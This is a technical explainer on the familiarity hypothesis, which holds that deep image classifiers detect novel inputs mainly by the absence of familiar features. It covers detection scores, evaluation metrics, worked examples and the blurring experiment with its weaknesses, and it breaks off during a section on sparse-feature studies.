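# The familiarity hypothesis: why deep novelty detectors succeed and fail

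## How an image classifier is used to detect unfamiliar inputs

In 2022, Thomas Dietterich and Alexander Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain how deep neural networks distinguish objects of an unknown kind from the kinds in their training data. It holds that the usual detectors respond to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of new ones. Most of these detectors are ordinary image classifiers. Engineers train a network to sort images into classes, then use a number from inside the network to measure how familiar an image is.

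### Why a classifier has to choose a known class

An image classifier assigns each input to one class from a list fixed when its training images are collected. The network has one output per class, so it gives even an unfamiliar object one of those labels. This is harmless only if the list is complete, which is often impossible. Biologists discover new species every year, so no training set for a species identifier contains them all. Manufacturers keep inventing vehicles, and a road-scene classifier has no label for the hoverboard, the electric unicycle or the roller ski if its training images predate them.

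Dietterich (2021), in the lecture course *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, describes a classifier his group built to assess the health of streams. It sorted photographs of insects into 54 classes with about 90% accuracy. But the United States alone has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and the nets also bring up pebbles, leaves and trash. In 2011 the group roughly estimated that, with the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the classifier would reject about 20% of known insects and accept about 20% of unknown ones. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was not usable until the unknown classes were handled.

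Bendale and Boult (2015) point out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that adding an "other" class of miscellaneous images to a classifier covers only the unknowns that somebody thought to collect. They also show that a network with 1,000 everyday classes and no "other" class labelled a photograph of rocks as a baseball.

### From image to class probabilities

The standard network first passes the image $x$ through a long stack of layers, the backbone, which turns it into a list of numbers $z = E(x)$. These are the features, usually a few hundred or a few thousand of them (384 in one network that Dietterich's group used), and each one responds to some pattern, or combination of patterns, that proved useful in training. The network then computes one raw score, or logit, for each known class $k$:

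$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$$

Here $w_k$ is a list of weights, one per feature, and $b_k$ is a constant. A feature with a positive weight counts as evidence for the class and one with a negative weight as evidence against it. Finally the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Training adjusts the backbone and the weights together, so that the correct class gets a probability close to 1 on the training images.

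Softmax probabilities always sum to 1, so an image of something unknown still has its full probability divided among the known classes. They also depend only on the differences between logits, so a class can receive a high probability without a high logit. Suppose that a network with three classes gives one image the logits 12, 4 and 3, and another image 5, −3 and −4. The second list is the first with 7 subtracted from each logit, so both images get a top probability of 0.9995, although every class has far weaker support in the second. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average top probability of 91%.

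### Four scores for familiarity

A detector of this type gives each image a score and flags the image as novel if the score is below a threshold. Four scores are relevant here. Papers differ on whether a high score means familiar or novel, but in the table it always means familiar.

| Score | Formula | Computed from |
|---|---|---|
| Max softmax | $\max_k p_k$ | the class probabilities |
| Max logit | $\max_k \ell_k$ | the largest logit alone |
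| Energy | $\log \sum_k e^{\ell_k}$ | all the logits |
| Mahalanobis | $-\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$ | the features |

Of the four scores, the max softmax score has been a standard baseline the longest. Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced it in a paper that also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). The max logit score skips the softmax step and so keeps the overall level of the logits. In the example above, it separates the two images easily, with scores of 12 and 5. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) found that the max logit score outperformed earlier methods on every large-scale task they tried, with high-resolution images and hundreds of classes.

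Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score (the table shows the negative of what they call the energy, which is the quantity they compare with the threshold). Their argument for it also explains what is wrong with the softmax. Taking the logarithm of the largest probability gives

$$\log \max_k p_k = \max_k \ell_k - \log \sum_k e^{\ell_k}$$

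which is the max logit score minus the energy score. Both terms tend to be higher for known images, so the subtraction cancels much of the signal. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One of its own test images and a photograph of a house number got top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, while their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

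The energy score always lies between the max logit and the max logit plus $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. When one logit is well above the rest, the two scores are nearly equal (12.0005 and 12 in the example). They differ more when the logits are flat, as is typical for unfamiliar images. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), familiar and unfamiliar images often have similar average logits, but the unfamiliar ones have a lower peak and higher values elsewhere. Energy remains a common starting point. *TriScore* (2026) builds on it after subtracting each class's average logit, because some classes have systematically high logits on known images regardless of what a particular image shows.

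The Mahalanobis score works on the features themselves. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) average the features of each class's training images to get a class mean $\mu_k$. They then compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which records how much each feature varies around the class means and which features vary together. The score is the negative squared distance from $z$ to the nearest class mean, with deviations counting less in directions where the training features vary more around their class means. They justify the score with a known result that if the features of every class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. This only suggests that the features are Gaussian, because a softmax classifier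 can also work well on features that are not.

### Grading a detector

A detector errs when it accepts a novel input as known (a missed novelty) or flags a known input as novel (a false novelty). Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so researchers prefer measures that do not depend on an arbitrary threshold. Two such measures are standard, and a made-up example shows how they differ.

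In an example with twenty known images and five novel ones, one known image scores 3, one scores 5, nine score at least 9 but less than 12, and nine score above 12. The novel images score 2, 4, 6, 7 and 12.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen novel image scores lower than a randomly chosen known one. The 5 novel and 20 known images here form 100 pairs. The novel image that scored 2 is below all 20 known images, the one that scored 4 is below 19 of them, the ones that scored 6 and 7 are each below 18 of them, and the one that scored 12 is below 9 of them. So 84 of the 100 pairs are ordered correctly, and the AUROC is 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

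FPR95 (false positive rate at 95%) is the share of novel images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the known images. Here 95% means nineteen images, so the threshold has to be 5, and the novel images with scores of 6, 7 and 12 pass. FPR95 is therefore 60%, which is poor. Most of this error comes from the known image with a score of 5. If it had scored 9, FPR95 would drop to 20%, while the AUROC would rise only slightly, to 0.86.

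FPR95 and AUROC also disagree in real results. For the CIFAR-10 network and the house numbers, Liu and colleagues report that the energy score cut FPR95 from 48% to 36% relative to max softmax, but its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.910 against 0.919. Averaged over six outside datasets, the energy score cut FPR95 from 51% to 33%, so it still accepted a third of the foreign images. A score can also rank images well when its raw values are misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.90 on the noise images that got 91% confidence, because real digits tended to get even higher probabilities.

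For safety purposes, Dietterich prefers to reverse FPR95 by fixing the share of novel inputs caught at 95% and counting the false alarms. In the example, this requires a threshold above 12, which flags eleven of the twenty known images. The designer can set the threshold for FPR95 using only known images, but setting this one requires some knowledge of how novel inputs will score, and the designer has no novel inputs.

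### Two tasks and two kinds of change

Researchers test these scores on two similar tasks. In open-set recognition, the classifier must label inputs from the known classes correctly and reject inputs from novel ones. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, formalise this as training on a set of classes $\mathcal{C}$ and testing on images from both $\mathcal{C}$ and a disjoint set of classes $\mathcal{U}$. For each image, the network returns a class and a score for whether the image belongs to any class in $\mathcal{C}$. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the broader task of deciding whether an input comes from a distribution that differs in any way from that of the training data.

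To test open-set recognition, researchers typically split one dataset. Dietterich gives the example of training on the handwritten digits 1 to 5 and testing on all ten digits. To test OOD detection, they add a second dataset, for example by training on digits and testing on digits mixed with pictures of clothing. Dietterich considers the second test easier, because the two datasets differ in both subject matter and how people collected the images. He also considers it less realistic, since a machine that reads postal codes is unlikely to receive pictures of clothing, though he makes an exception for changes in lighting or camera.

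*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) makes a distinction that applies to both tasks. A semantic shift is a change in the attributes that determine an image's class, while a covariate shift is a change in attributes that can vary without changing the class. In the paper's example, a self-driving car's perception system has learned to recognise cars by day. A bicycle is then a semantic shift, and a car at night is a covariate shift. The system may well perform worse on the car at night, even though the class is familiar.

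In open-set recognition, flagging the car at night is an error, a false novelty, but an OOD benchmark may count it as correct. Tests that use a second dataset usually mix both shifts, so a good result doesn't show which one the score detected. The figures of Wang and colleagues fit Dietterich's view of the relative difficulty of the two shifts, though the comparison is loose because the datasets differ. With a standard network, the max logit score reached an average AUROC of 0.944 on six outside datasets and 0.903 on four benchmarks with held-out classes. Across both groups, max logit reached 0.925, energy 0.926 and max softmax 0.916.

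### Why the success of the largest logit needs explaining

Statisticians treated novelty as a problem of outliers long before deep learning, and this works well with hand-made measurements. For example, the iris data that Ronald Fisher used in 1936 contain petal and sepal measurements for three species. Suppose the known classes are *versicolor* and *virginica* and the held-out species is *setosa*. Its petals are much shorter, so its flowers form a separate group on a plot of petal length against sepal length, and any method that measures distance from the known flowers will find them. If one of the other two species is held out instead, these measurements still distinguish most of its flowers. Dietterich's group confirmed on a large scale that outlier detection works well with such data, using eight algorithms on 11,888 test sets that they built from 19 collections of measurements. Distance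 to the nearest neighbours in the training data was among the best performers.

The features $z$ of a deep network are also a list of measurements, but they are learned instead of chosen. It was natural to expect a novel object's features to be separated from those of known objects, as *setosa* is from the other irises. Bendale and Boult measured how far an image's class scores lay from the average scores of its predicted class. This worked better than a threshold on the softmax, but it could miss images from a novel class closely related to a known one, because their scores could be near the class average even when overall activation was low. Bendale and Boult therefore kept a plain confidence threshold alongside the distance.

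The Mahalanobis score did better than max softmax in its first tests. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the novel data, Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.899 for max softmax. The Mahalanobis score reached 0.991 after they perturbed the input images and added distances from earlier layers. So distances in a deep network do carry some information about novelty. But house numbers differ from photographs of animals and vehicles in many ways besides their class, and this test compared the Mahalanobis score with max softmax, not with the largest logit.

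The results are different on held-out classes. Researchers had claimed large gains over max softmax for several methods, including OpenHybrid, which estimates the density of the known images in feature space and treats sparse regions as novel. In his lecture, Dietterich quotes an AUROC of 0.883 for OpenHybrid and 0.677 for max softmax, with six known and four novel classes from CIFAR-10. Vaze and colleagues then trained the ordinary classifier more carefully, which also made it more accurate on its known classes, and replaced the softmax with the max logit score. Their classifier was competitive with or better than the specialised methods, including OpenHybrid, and set new records on four of six standard benchmarks. When Dietterich and Guyer compared the Mahalanobis score with the max logit score on held-out classes, the Mahalanobis score did much worse.

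This is odd because the largest logit is itself computed from $z$. It is a single weighted sum of the features, with weights trained to tell the known classes apart, and it discards the other information in $z$. The Mahalanobis score uses every feature and still does worse. Dietterich partly explained this in a 2021 lecture. Training a classifier produces features that can separate the labelled classes, but it doesn't require those features to represent novel objects differently from the known classes.

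## What the familiarity hypothesis claims

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) claim that the "standard model", their name for an ordinary classifier with the max logit score (its largest logit), "succeeds primarily by detecting the absence of familiar features in an image" rather than "the presence of novel features". On their view, a classifier of animals and vehicles gives a teapot a low score because the teapot has no fur or wheels, not because it has a spout and a lid.

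The word "primarily" makes this a claim about proportions, so a few images whose scores drop for some other reason would not refute it. The word "feature" has two senses here. A familiar feature is one of the numbers in $z$, a detector that the network learned in training and that serves as evidence for a known class. A novel feature is a property of the object, such as a spout, that sets it apart from the known classes. To detect a spout, the network would need some number that changes because the spout is there.

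Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, instead define familiar features as all those that the network has learned to represent meaningfully, and novel features as whatever else the image contains. A feature that the network computes but that no class uses would be familiar by their definition, though not by the one above.

### A worked example with three features

Suppose a classifier has three classes (dog, car and plane) and three features, which respond to fur, wheels and wings. Each feature is positive when its pattern is in the image and zero otherwise, which is how Dietterich and Guyer first describe the features of a deep network. Each feature has a weight of 2 for its own class and −1 for the other two, and there are no constants $b_k$.

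| Image | Fur | Wheel | Wing | Dog logit | Car logit | Plane logit | Max logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | −3 | −3 | 6 |
| Wolf | 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 5.6 | −2.8 | −2.8 | 5.6 |
| Teapot | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The dog logit is 2 × 3 = 6 for the dog and 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.3 for the teapot. With a threshold of 4, the detector flags the teapot and accepts the wolf, although both belong to novel classes. The teapot scores low because it activates all three features only weakly, while the wolf scores high because it has almost as much fur as a dog. Neither score depends on a feature specific to teapots or wolves.

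The weights of each feature add up to zero across the classes, and Dietterich and Guyer report that this is almost exactly true of their own networks. The softmax does not determine this sum, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves its output unchanged. The sum stayed near zero because the networks started with weights close to zero and were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A positive weight therefore means that the feature raises the logit of that class relative to the average. In the example, the logits of any image also add up to zero, so the max logit is the amount by which the top class exceeds the average, and it shrinks to zero as the feature activations do.

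### Presence features and absence features

Some real features fire more strongly when a pattern is missing. Many networks contain units that replace negative numbers with zero. Such a unit can subtract the response to fur from a large positive constant, so its output is high when fur is absent.

To tell the two kinds apart, Dietterich and Guyer blur the object in an image, leave the background sharp and compare the features before and after. If $z_{ij}$ is the activation of feature $j$ on image $i$, and $\tilde z_{ij}$ is its activation on the blurred version, then the "on-object" score of the feature for class $k$ is the average change over the $N_k$ images of that class:

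$$OO(j,k) = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\left(z_{ij}-\tilde z_{ij}\right)$$

A feature is a presence feature for the class if this score is above 0.02, which means that blurring the object weakens the feature. It is an absence feature if the score is below −0.02, and neutral in between. A single feature can respond to a combination of patterns, so the score measures only a net effect. A feature that responds to the object's outline may also look neutral, because the outline survives the blurring.

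Each presence or absence feature can have a positive or negative weight for the class, which gives four types. The examples here are invented and refer to the class dog.

| Type | Blurring the object makes the feature | Weight | Effect of blurring on the dog logit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | weaker | positive | lowers it | fur |
| Negative absence | stronger | negative | lowers it | wheel-like shapes that appear faintly in a blurred dog |
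| Negative presence | weaker | negative | raises it | shine, which a glossy coat triggers but which is evidence for a car |
| Positive absence | stronger | positive | raises it | soft focus, which is common in photographs of pets |

Dietterich and Guyer then restate their hypothesis more precisely. They claim that positive presence and negative absence features cause most of the change in the max logit score, and that the other two types have only a small effect.

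Suppose that blurring the dog changes its fur, wheel and wing features from (3, 0, 0) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Fur drops by 2.6 and has a positive weight for dog, so it is a positive presence feature. The wheel and wing features each rise by 0.3 and have negative weights, so they are negative absence features. The teapot's highest logit is for dog, and it is 5.7 lower than the known dog's. The missing fur accounts for 5.0 of this difference, and the faint wheel and wing responses account for the other 0.7.

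The refined claim is slightly broader than the original one. A photograph of a dog in a car might have the features (3, 3, 0). Its dog logit is 3 instead of 6, although no fur is missing. The whole drop comes from the wheel feature, which is normally low on dogs. The refined claim covers this case because the wheel is a negative absence feature for dogs. The original sentence does not mention that a familiar pattern in an unusual place can lower the score. This difference hardly matters in Dietterich and Guyer's measurements, because positive presence features accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

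### A feature that no class uses

If we add a fourth feature to the network that responds to handles and give it a weight of zero for every class, the teapot's logits stay at 0.3, −0.3 and 0 whether the handle feature is 0, 5 or 500. Its max softmax and energy scores do not change either. The handle feature distinguishes teapots from all the known classes, but none of these scores depends on it.

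Training would not produce such a feature on purpose. With the usual training loss, the signal that tells the backbone how to adjust feature $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,w_{jk}$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If all the weights $w_{jk}$ are zero, the signal is zero too. Training then neither strengthens the handle feature nor removes it, so if a network has one, it is a by-product.

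Real networks have a milder version of this. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, note that a class typically has weights close to zero for many features, so these features contribute almost nothing to its logit. They call this attenuation. They compared 40 images from one class of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with outside images for which the same class had the highest logit. The features of the two groups looked clearly different, but the average logits were close, at 8.96 and 8.14. The comparison covers one class and a selected group of outside images, so it shows that the effect exists but not how common it is.

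They also found that every feature has a high weight for at least one class. A handle feature in a real network would probably have one for a class such as suitcases. A strong response to the teapot's handle would then raise the suitcase logit and could make the teapot look more familiar.

### The argument in four premises

Dietterich and Guyer do not number the steps of their argument, but it has four:

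1. Training builds features that separate the known classes from one another.
2. Objects from novel classes activate these features less than known objects do.
3. The score of a novel object is low because of this loss of activation.
4. Nothing in the network encodes the novelty itself.

Premise 1 is the point Dietterich made in his lecture. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network trained to tell cars from trucks, which need not learn what distinguishes a dog from both. Wang and colleagues add that training makes a classifier insensitive to attributes that can vary within a class. Features that separate the known classes well may therefore register other changes poorly.

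Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. A feature that separates cars from trucks could fire strongly on a dog, and Li and colleagues warn that the network may then confidently label the dog a truck. Dietterich and Guyer expect weak activations because a novel object contains fewer of the patterns relevant to any known class.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had earlier given a different reason, which concerns training and not the parts of objects. Before training, the features of all images lie close to a single point. Training then changes the features of an image $x$ at the rate

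$$\frac{dz(x)}{dt} = -\sum_m \Theta(x,x_m)\,g_m$$

Here $g_m$ is the error signal from training image $x_m$. The factor $\Theta(x,x_m)$ measures how much an adjustment made for $x_m$ also moves the features of $x$, and it is large when the network processes the two images similarly. The features of known images therefore move far from the starting point, while those of images unlike the training data stay near it. Huang and colleagues observed this in a network trained on handwritten digits, where the features of digits moved away but those of clothing pictures did not move far. By the same reasoning, the features of a wolf should move almost as far as those of a dog. Premise 2 is therefore only a tendency, and its exceptions are likely to be the novel classes that most resemble known ones.

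Premise 3 is a causal claim, so it isn't enough to observe that novel images have both weak features and low scores. A score could also fall because a novel object activates features with negative weights. To tell which happens, Dietterich and Guyer use blurring to measure how much of the drop each feature accounts for.

Some apparent support for the hypothesis does not bear on this question. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes its experiments as completely in accordance with the hypothesis. With handwritten digits as the known data, the detector was worse at detecting characters from other alphabets than at detecting noise. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, it was worse at detecting resized photographs than cropped ones. But noise lacks the strokes found in digits and also contains patterns that digits never have. A detector of novel patterns should therefore also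 detect noise easily, so the result fits either explanation.

### A modest reading and a strong one

Premises 1 to 3 make up a modest reading of the hypothesis, which explains why particular scores work, above all the max logit. It leaves open whether a better score could detect signs of novelty in the same network. Adding premise 4 gives the strong reading, on which any score computed from the learned representation can detect only the absence of familiar features, however it combines the features.

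Dietterich and Guyer lean towards the strong reading but hedge it. They write in their conclusion that reliance on familiarity "appears to be an inherent consequence" of learning from data that lacks the novel classes. Elsewhere they speculate that the max logit would still work well even if the learned features could represent novel objects well. That would make premise 4 false but leave the modest reading intact. Sivaprasad and Fritz drop the hedge in their summary of the hypothesis, attributing to Dietterich and Guyer the view that detection by familiarity is inevitable. Rabinowitz and colleagues accept the modest reading as a description of existing methods, but they believe that the attenuated features hold useful information about novelty, which contradicts the strong reading.

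The step from premise 1 to premise 4 is the weakest part of the strong reading. A network could represent spouts even if training gives it no reason to. The handle feature, for example, could survive as a by-product. The answer may also differ between layers. In the example, the logits contain no trace of the handle, but the features $z$ do. A trace of a feature could also exist in earlier layers and disappear before $z$, and Wang and colleagues found that house numbers activate the early layers of a CIFAR-10 network differently from CIFAR-10 test images.

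Premise 4 is false only if some feature, or combination of features, changes because of what is new in the object. Researchers can train a second classifier, an oracle detector, on the features of images labeled as known or novel. If it separates the two groups well, the features do hold information about novelty. But this alone doesn't refute the premise, because that information may consist entirely of weak activations, which reflect the absence of familiar features.

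### How missing familiarity differs from uncertainty, distance and low density

Researchers often describe novelty detection in terms of uncertainty, distance or probability, and each can give a different result from familiarity. The table uses the original network with three features. It assumes that the average dog has features (3, 0, 0), the average car (0, 3, 0) and the average plane (0, 0, 3), and it uses straight-line distance.

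| Image | Features | Max logit | Top probability | Distance to nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | (3, 0, 0) | 6 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Dog in a car | (3, 3, 0) | 3 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Faint trace of fur | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.91 | 2 |
| Unusually furry dog | (6, 0, 0) | 12 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Blank wall | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.33 | 3 |

Uncertainty is about which known class to choose. The dog in a car strongly matches two classes, so its top probability is only 0.50, although everything in the picture is familiar. The faint trace of fur gets 0.91 because it gives a little evidence for dog and none for any other class. The max softmax score therefore ranks the dog in a car as more novel, while the max logit ranks the trace of fur as more novel. Huang and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty from novelty, noting that datasets with many classes contain more ambiguous images, which are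 hard to classify without being out of distribution.

Dietterich and Guyer accept that the max logit can be interpreted as a measure of uncertainty, but they prefer to focus on the representation because it suggests different remedies. Many researchers try to improve detection by modelling epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having limited data, for example by training several networks and comparing their answers. Dietterich and Guyer expect only modest gains from this if all the networks depend on familiar features, and they think such an ensemble has to explore different representations to gain much more.

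A distance score counts departures in all directions equally. The unusually furry dog and the blank wall are both 3 away from the nearest class average, but their max logits are 12 and 0. Distance can also use features that the logits leave out. If known images have no handles, a strong response from the handle feature moves the teapot further from every class average, so a distance score could in principle detect that the image contains something new.

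The Mahalanobis score has this ability, but its single covariance matrix ignores which features matter to which class. Dietterich and Guyer therefore correctly predicted that it would perform worse than the max logit, which uses separate weights for each class. This result does not rule out measuring familiarity by distance. Sivaprasad and Fritz use the word more broadly, computing familiarity as the distance from an image to its two nearest neighbours in the training data.

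An image has low probability density when similar images are rare in the training distribution. A photo of a dog from an odd angle may be rare but still show plenty of fur, so it can have a high max logit. Conversely, generative models that estimate how probable an image is under the training distribution sometimes give images from outside that distribution a higher probability than images from within it. Li and colleagues make a related distinction between outliers, which may be rare images from the training distribution, and images from a different distribution.

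## The experiment that traced low scores to missing features

According to premise 3, novel objects get a low max logit mainly because they activate familiar features weakly, not because they activate features that count against their predicted class. To test this, Dietterich and Guyer counted the features activated by known and novel images, then broke individual scores down into each feature's contribution.

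### Counting active features

Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six classes of CIFAR-10 and held out the other four. They then counted how many features in $z$ exceeded a threshold on each image. With the threshold at 1, known images averaged about 10 such features and novel images about 6.

They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, using ten known and ten novel classes. At thresholds from 0 to 5, novel images consistently activated fewer features than known ones. This fits an earlier observation by Vaze and colleagues that the average length of the feature vector grew much more during training for known classes than for unknown ones. The counts also show that known images activate more features, which length alone can't establish because one very strong feature can make a vector long.

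The counts support premise 2 but don't establish premise 3, because the logit rises if a feature with a weight of −1 falls silent. What matters for the score is the contribution $c_{ijk}$ of each feature $j$ to the logit of class $k$ on image $i$, which is its activation times its weight:

$$\ell_{ik} = b_k + \sum_j c_{ijk}, \qquad c_{ijk} = w_{jk}\,z_{ij}$$

Dietterich and Guyer therefore repeated the CIFAR-100 count with contributions in place of activations. For the images that the network assigned to each class, they counted the contributions whose absolute value exceeded a threshold. Novel images had fewer of these large contributions than known images in all ten known classes. If novel objects scored low because they produced strong evidence against the class, the count would include those negative contributions too, so the result is weak evidence against that explanation. It is weak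 because the count ignores sign. An image with six contributions of 1 has the same count as an image with three contributions of 1 and three of −1, but the first set adds 6 to the logit and the second adds nothing.

Real features in the CIFAR-100 network were also less specialised than the fur and wheel detectors of the worked example. Dietterich and Guyer counted a feature as active on a known image if its activation was in the top 40% of all activations. Most features were active on 30% to 50% of the images, and all were active on at least 20%. With ten classes, a feature that responded to only one of them would be active on about 10%. So a "missing familiar feature" is usually a weaker response in a detector that several classes share, rather than the absence of a nameable part such as a tail.

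### Blurring the object

Dietterich and Guyer needed to blur an object and nothing else, so they used PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have marked the pixels of each object. They chose eight classes as known and seven as novel, and added 295,434 ImageNet images to the training data.

A feature's on-object score for a class is the average drop in its value when the objects of that class are blurred. Suppose a feature has the values 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6 on three photographs of dogs, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 once the dogs are blurred. The drops are 0.8, 0.4 and 0, so the on-object score for dogs is 0.4. This is far above the cut-off of 0.02, so the feature counts as a presence feature for dogs even though blurring the third dog had no effect on it. The same feature may be neutral for another class.

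The cut-off of 0.02 is low. The average activation in the CIFAR-100 network was 0.34, and a change of 0.02 is probably small in the different network used for PASCAL VOC too. A feature that responds mainly to the background can therefore count as a presence feature if the object affects it slightly. A higher cut-off would have moved some features into the neutral group, and possibly some of the lost activation with them.

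### Splitting a low score into its parts

Let $\bar c_{jk}$ be the average contribution of feature $j$ on known images of class $k$, and $\bar\ell_k$ the average logit of that class on the same images. The constant $b_k$ is the same for every image, so it cancels, and the shortfall of a novel image $i$ is

$$\bar\ell_k - \ell_{ik} = \sum_j \left(\bar c_{jk} - c_{ijk}\right)$$

Each term is the part of the shortfall due to one feature. Adding up the terms separately for each of the four feature types, such as positive presence features, shows how much of the shortfall each type accounts for.

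In Dietterich and Guyer's experiment, the score of one novel image, number 838, dropped by about 7.5. Positive presence features accounted for 6.232 of the drop, and the other three types of feature for 1.114, 0.050 and 0.130. So 83% of the drop came from features that normally respond to objects of the predicted class and count in favour of that class, but were weak in this image.

They then did the same for all 857 novel images and plotted each feature type's contribution, with the images ordered from most to least novel according to the detector. The contribution of positive presence features fell steeply along this ordering and accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. In the journal version, Dietterich and Guyer likewise trace most of the score to weaker responses from features that react to the object and have positive weights. Each point on the plotted lines is smoothed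 over a quarter of the images, or about 214, so the lines show the overall trend, but individual images can depart from it.

The novel images at the far end of the ordering are the hardest to detect. Their familiar features were as active as in known images, or more so. The wolf in the worked example illustrates this, with nearly as much fur as a dog. A detector that relies on missing familiar features has no basis for flagging such an image as novel.

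### How much of the result is arithmetic

A logit is a sum, so a low logit must have some low terms. Unsurprisingly, the novel images with the highest scores have strong contributions, since the detector ranks images by the sum of those contributions. Arithmetic does not determine which type of feature changes, so that required an experiment. Each possibility would have had a different meaning.

| Type of feature | Change that lowers the logit | What it would mean if this type dominated |
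|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | fires less | Familiar evidence for the class is missing, as the hypothesis claims |
| Negative absence | fires more | The image contains patterns that count against the class |
| Negative presence | fires more | The image has more of a misleading pattern that the class itself tends to show |
| Positive absence | fires less | Evidence that the class's objects normally weaken or hide is missing |
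| Neutral | either, depending on the weight | The cause lies in the background, the outline or some mixture |

If negative absence features had dominated, novel objects would have scored low because they activated something, for example because a teapot looked slightly like a wheel. That would have refuted the original sentence of the hypothesis but not the refined version, which includes negative absence features. If any of the last three rows had dominated, both versions would have been false. The result could easily have been different, so it supports the original sentence in particular.

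The analysis does not show that specific parts are missing, because a general weakening of all responses would give the same result. Suppose that the network responds to a novel dog-like animal with exactly half the activation of a known dog in every feature, perhaps because the whole image is unlike its training data. In the worked example, the features go from (3, 0, 0) to (1.5, 0, 0), and the dog logit falls from 6 to 3. The whole shortfall is again due to a positive presence feature, because a known dog's logit comes from that feature. General weakening and the loss of particular parts both count as an absence of familiar features, but they have different causes. General weakening is closer to the account of Huang and colleagues, in which the features of unfamiliar images stay near their starting point during training.

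The analysis also cannot test premise 4, because a feature that no class uses, like the handle feature, never appears in the decomposition. The experiment therefore supports only the modest reading of the hypothesis.

### Weak points of the experiment

Dietterich and Guyer acknowledge that outlines survive the blurring, so features that respond to shape may count as neutral, and the plot does not show neutral features. The direction of the resulting error is unknown. If shape features activate less on novel objects, the experiment underestimates how much familiar evidence is missing, but if novel shapes activate features with negative weights, it underestimates the evidence against the class.

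Blurring an object also adds a smooth patch, which is unusual in a sharp photograph, and the network may respond to the patch itself. The on-object score can't separate this response from the effect of losing the object. Erasing the object and filling the gap with plausible background would be a useful check, as would blurring an equally large patch of background.

Dietterich and Guyer also apply labels derived from known objects to novel images. A feature that responds to the dogs in dog photographs may have a low value on a photograph of another animal for reasons other than the animal itself. The novel photograph may be darker or more cluttered, or its object may be smaller. A weak feature plausibly means that the object lacks what the feature detects, but the experiment doesn't test this separately.

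The most serious limitation is that the detector performed poorly. On the PASCAL VOC images, the max logit score had an AUROC of 0.671, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.642 to 0.700, so it ranked about a third of the pairs of known and novel images in the wrong order. Its AUROC on the held-out classes of CIFAR-10 was 0.883. When Dietterich and Guyer replaced the known PASCAL VOC objects with blurred versions, the AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540, little better than guessing.

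The hypothesis is meant to explain why the standard model succeeds, but the model had only modest success in this experiment. The detector worked well on CIFAR-10, where the published evidence is a count of active features, which can't rule out the competing explanation. The detector worked badly where the researchers could decompose the score by type, so the decomposition, though exact for each image, doesn't show how a good detector behaves. The researchers also used a single collection of photographs, with one division into known and novel classes. A different division might leave more or fewer novel classes that share parts with known ones.

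### Evidence from sparse features

Later researchers have examined individual features in larger networks, although none of the studies discussed here repeats the blurring experiment. Two of the studies use sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a list of activations as a much longer list with only a few non-zero entries, then reconstruct the original from it. Researchers hope that each entry in the long list will stand for one recognisable concept, whereas a single feature in $z$ often responds to a mixture of concepts.

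*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) comes closest to testing premise 2. They used a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Their autoencoder expanded the transformer's 768 final features into 7,680 sparse ones, of which exactly 128 could be active on any image. For each class, they defined the core features as the 5% of sparse features with the highest average activation on training images. Different classes had almost entirely different core features, except for related classes such as breeds of cat.

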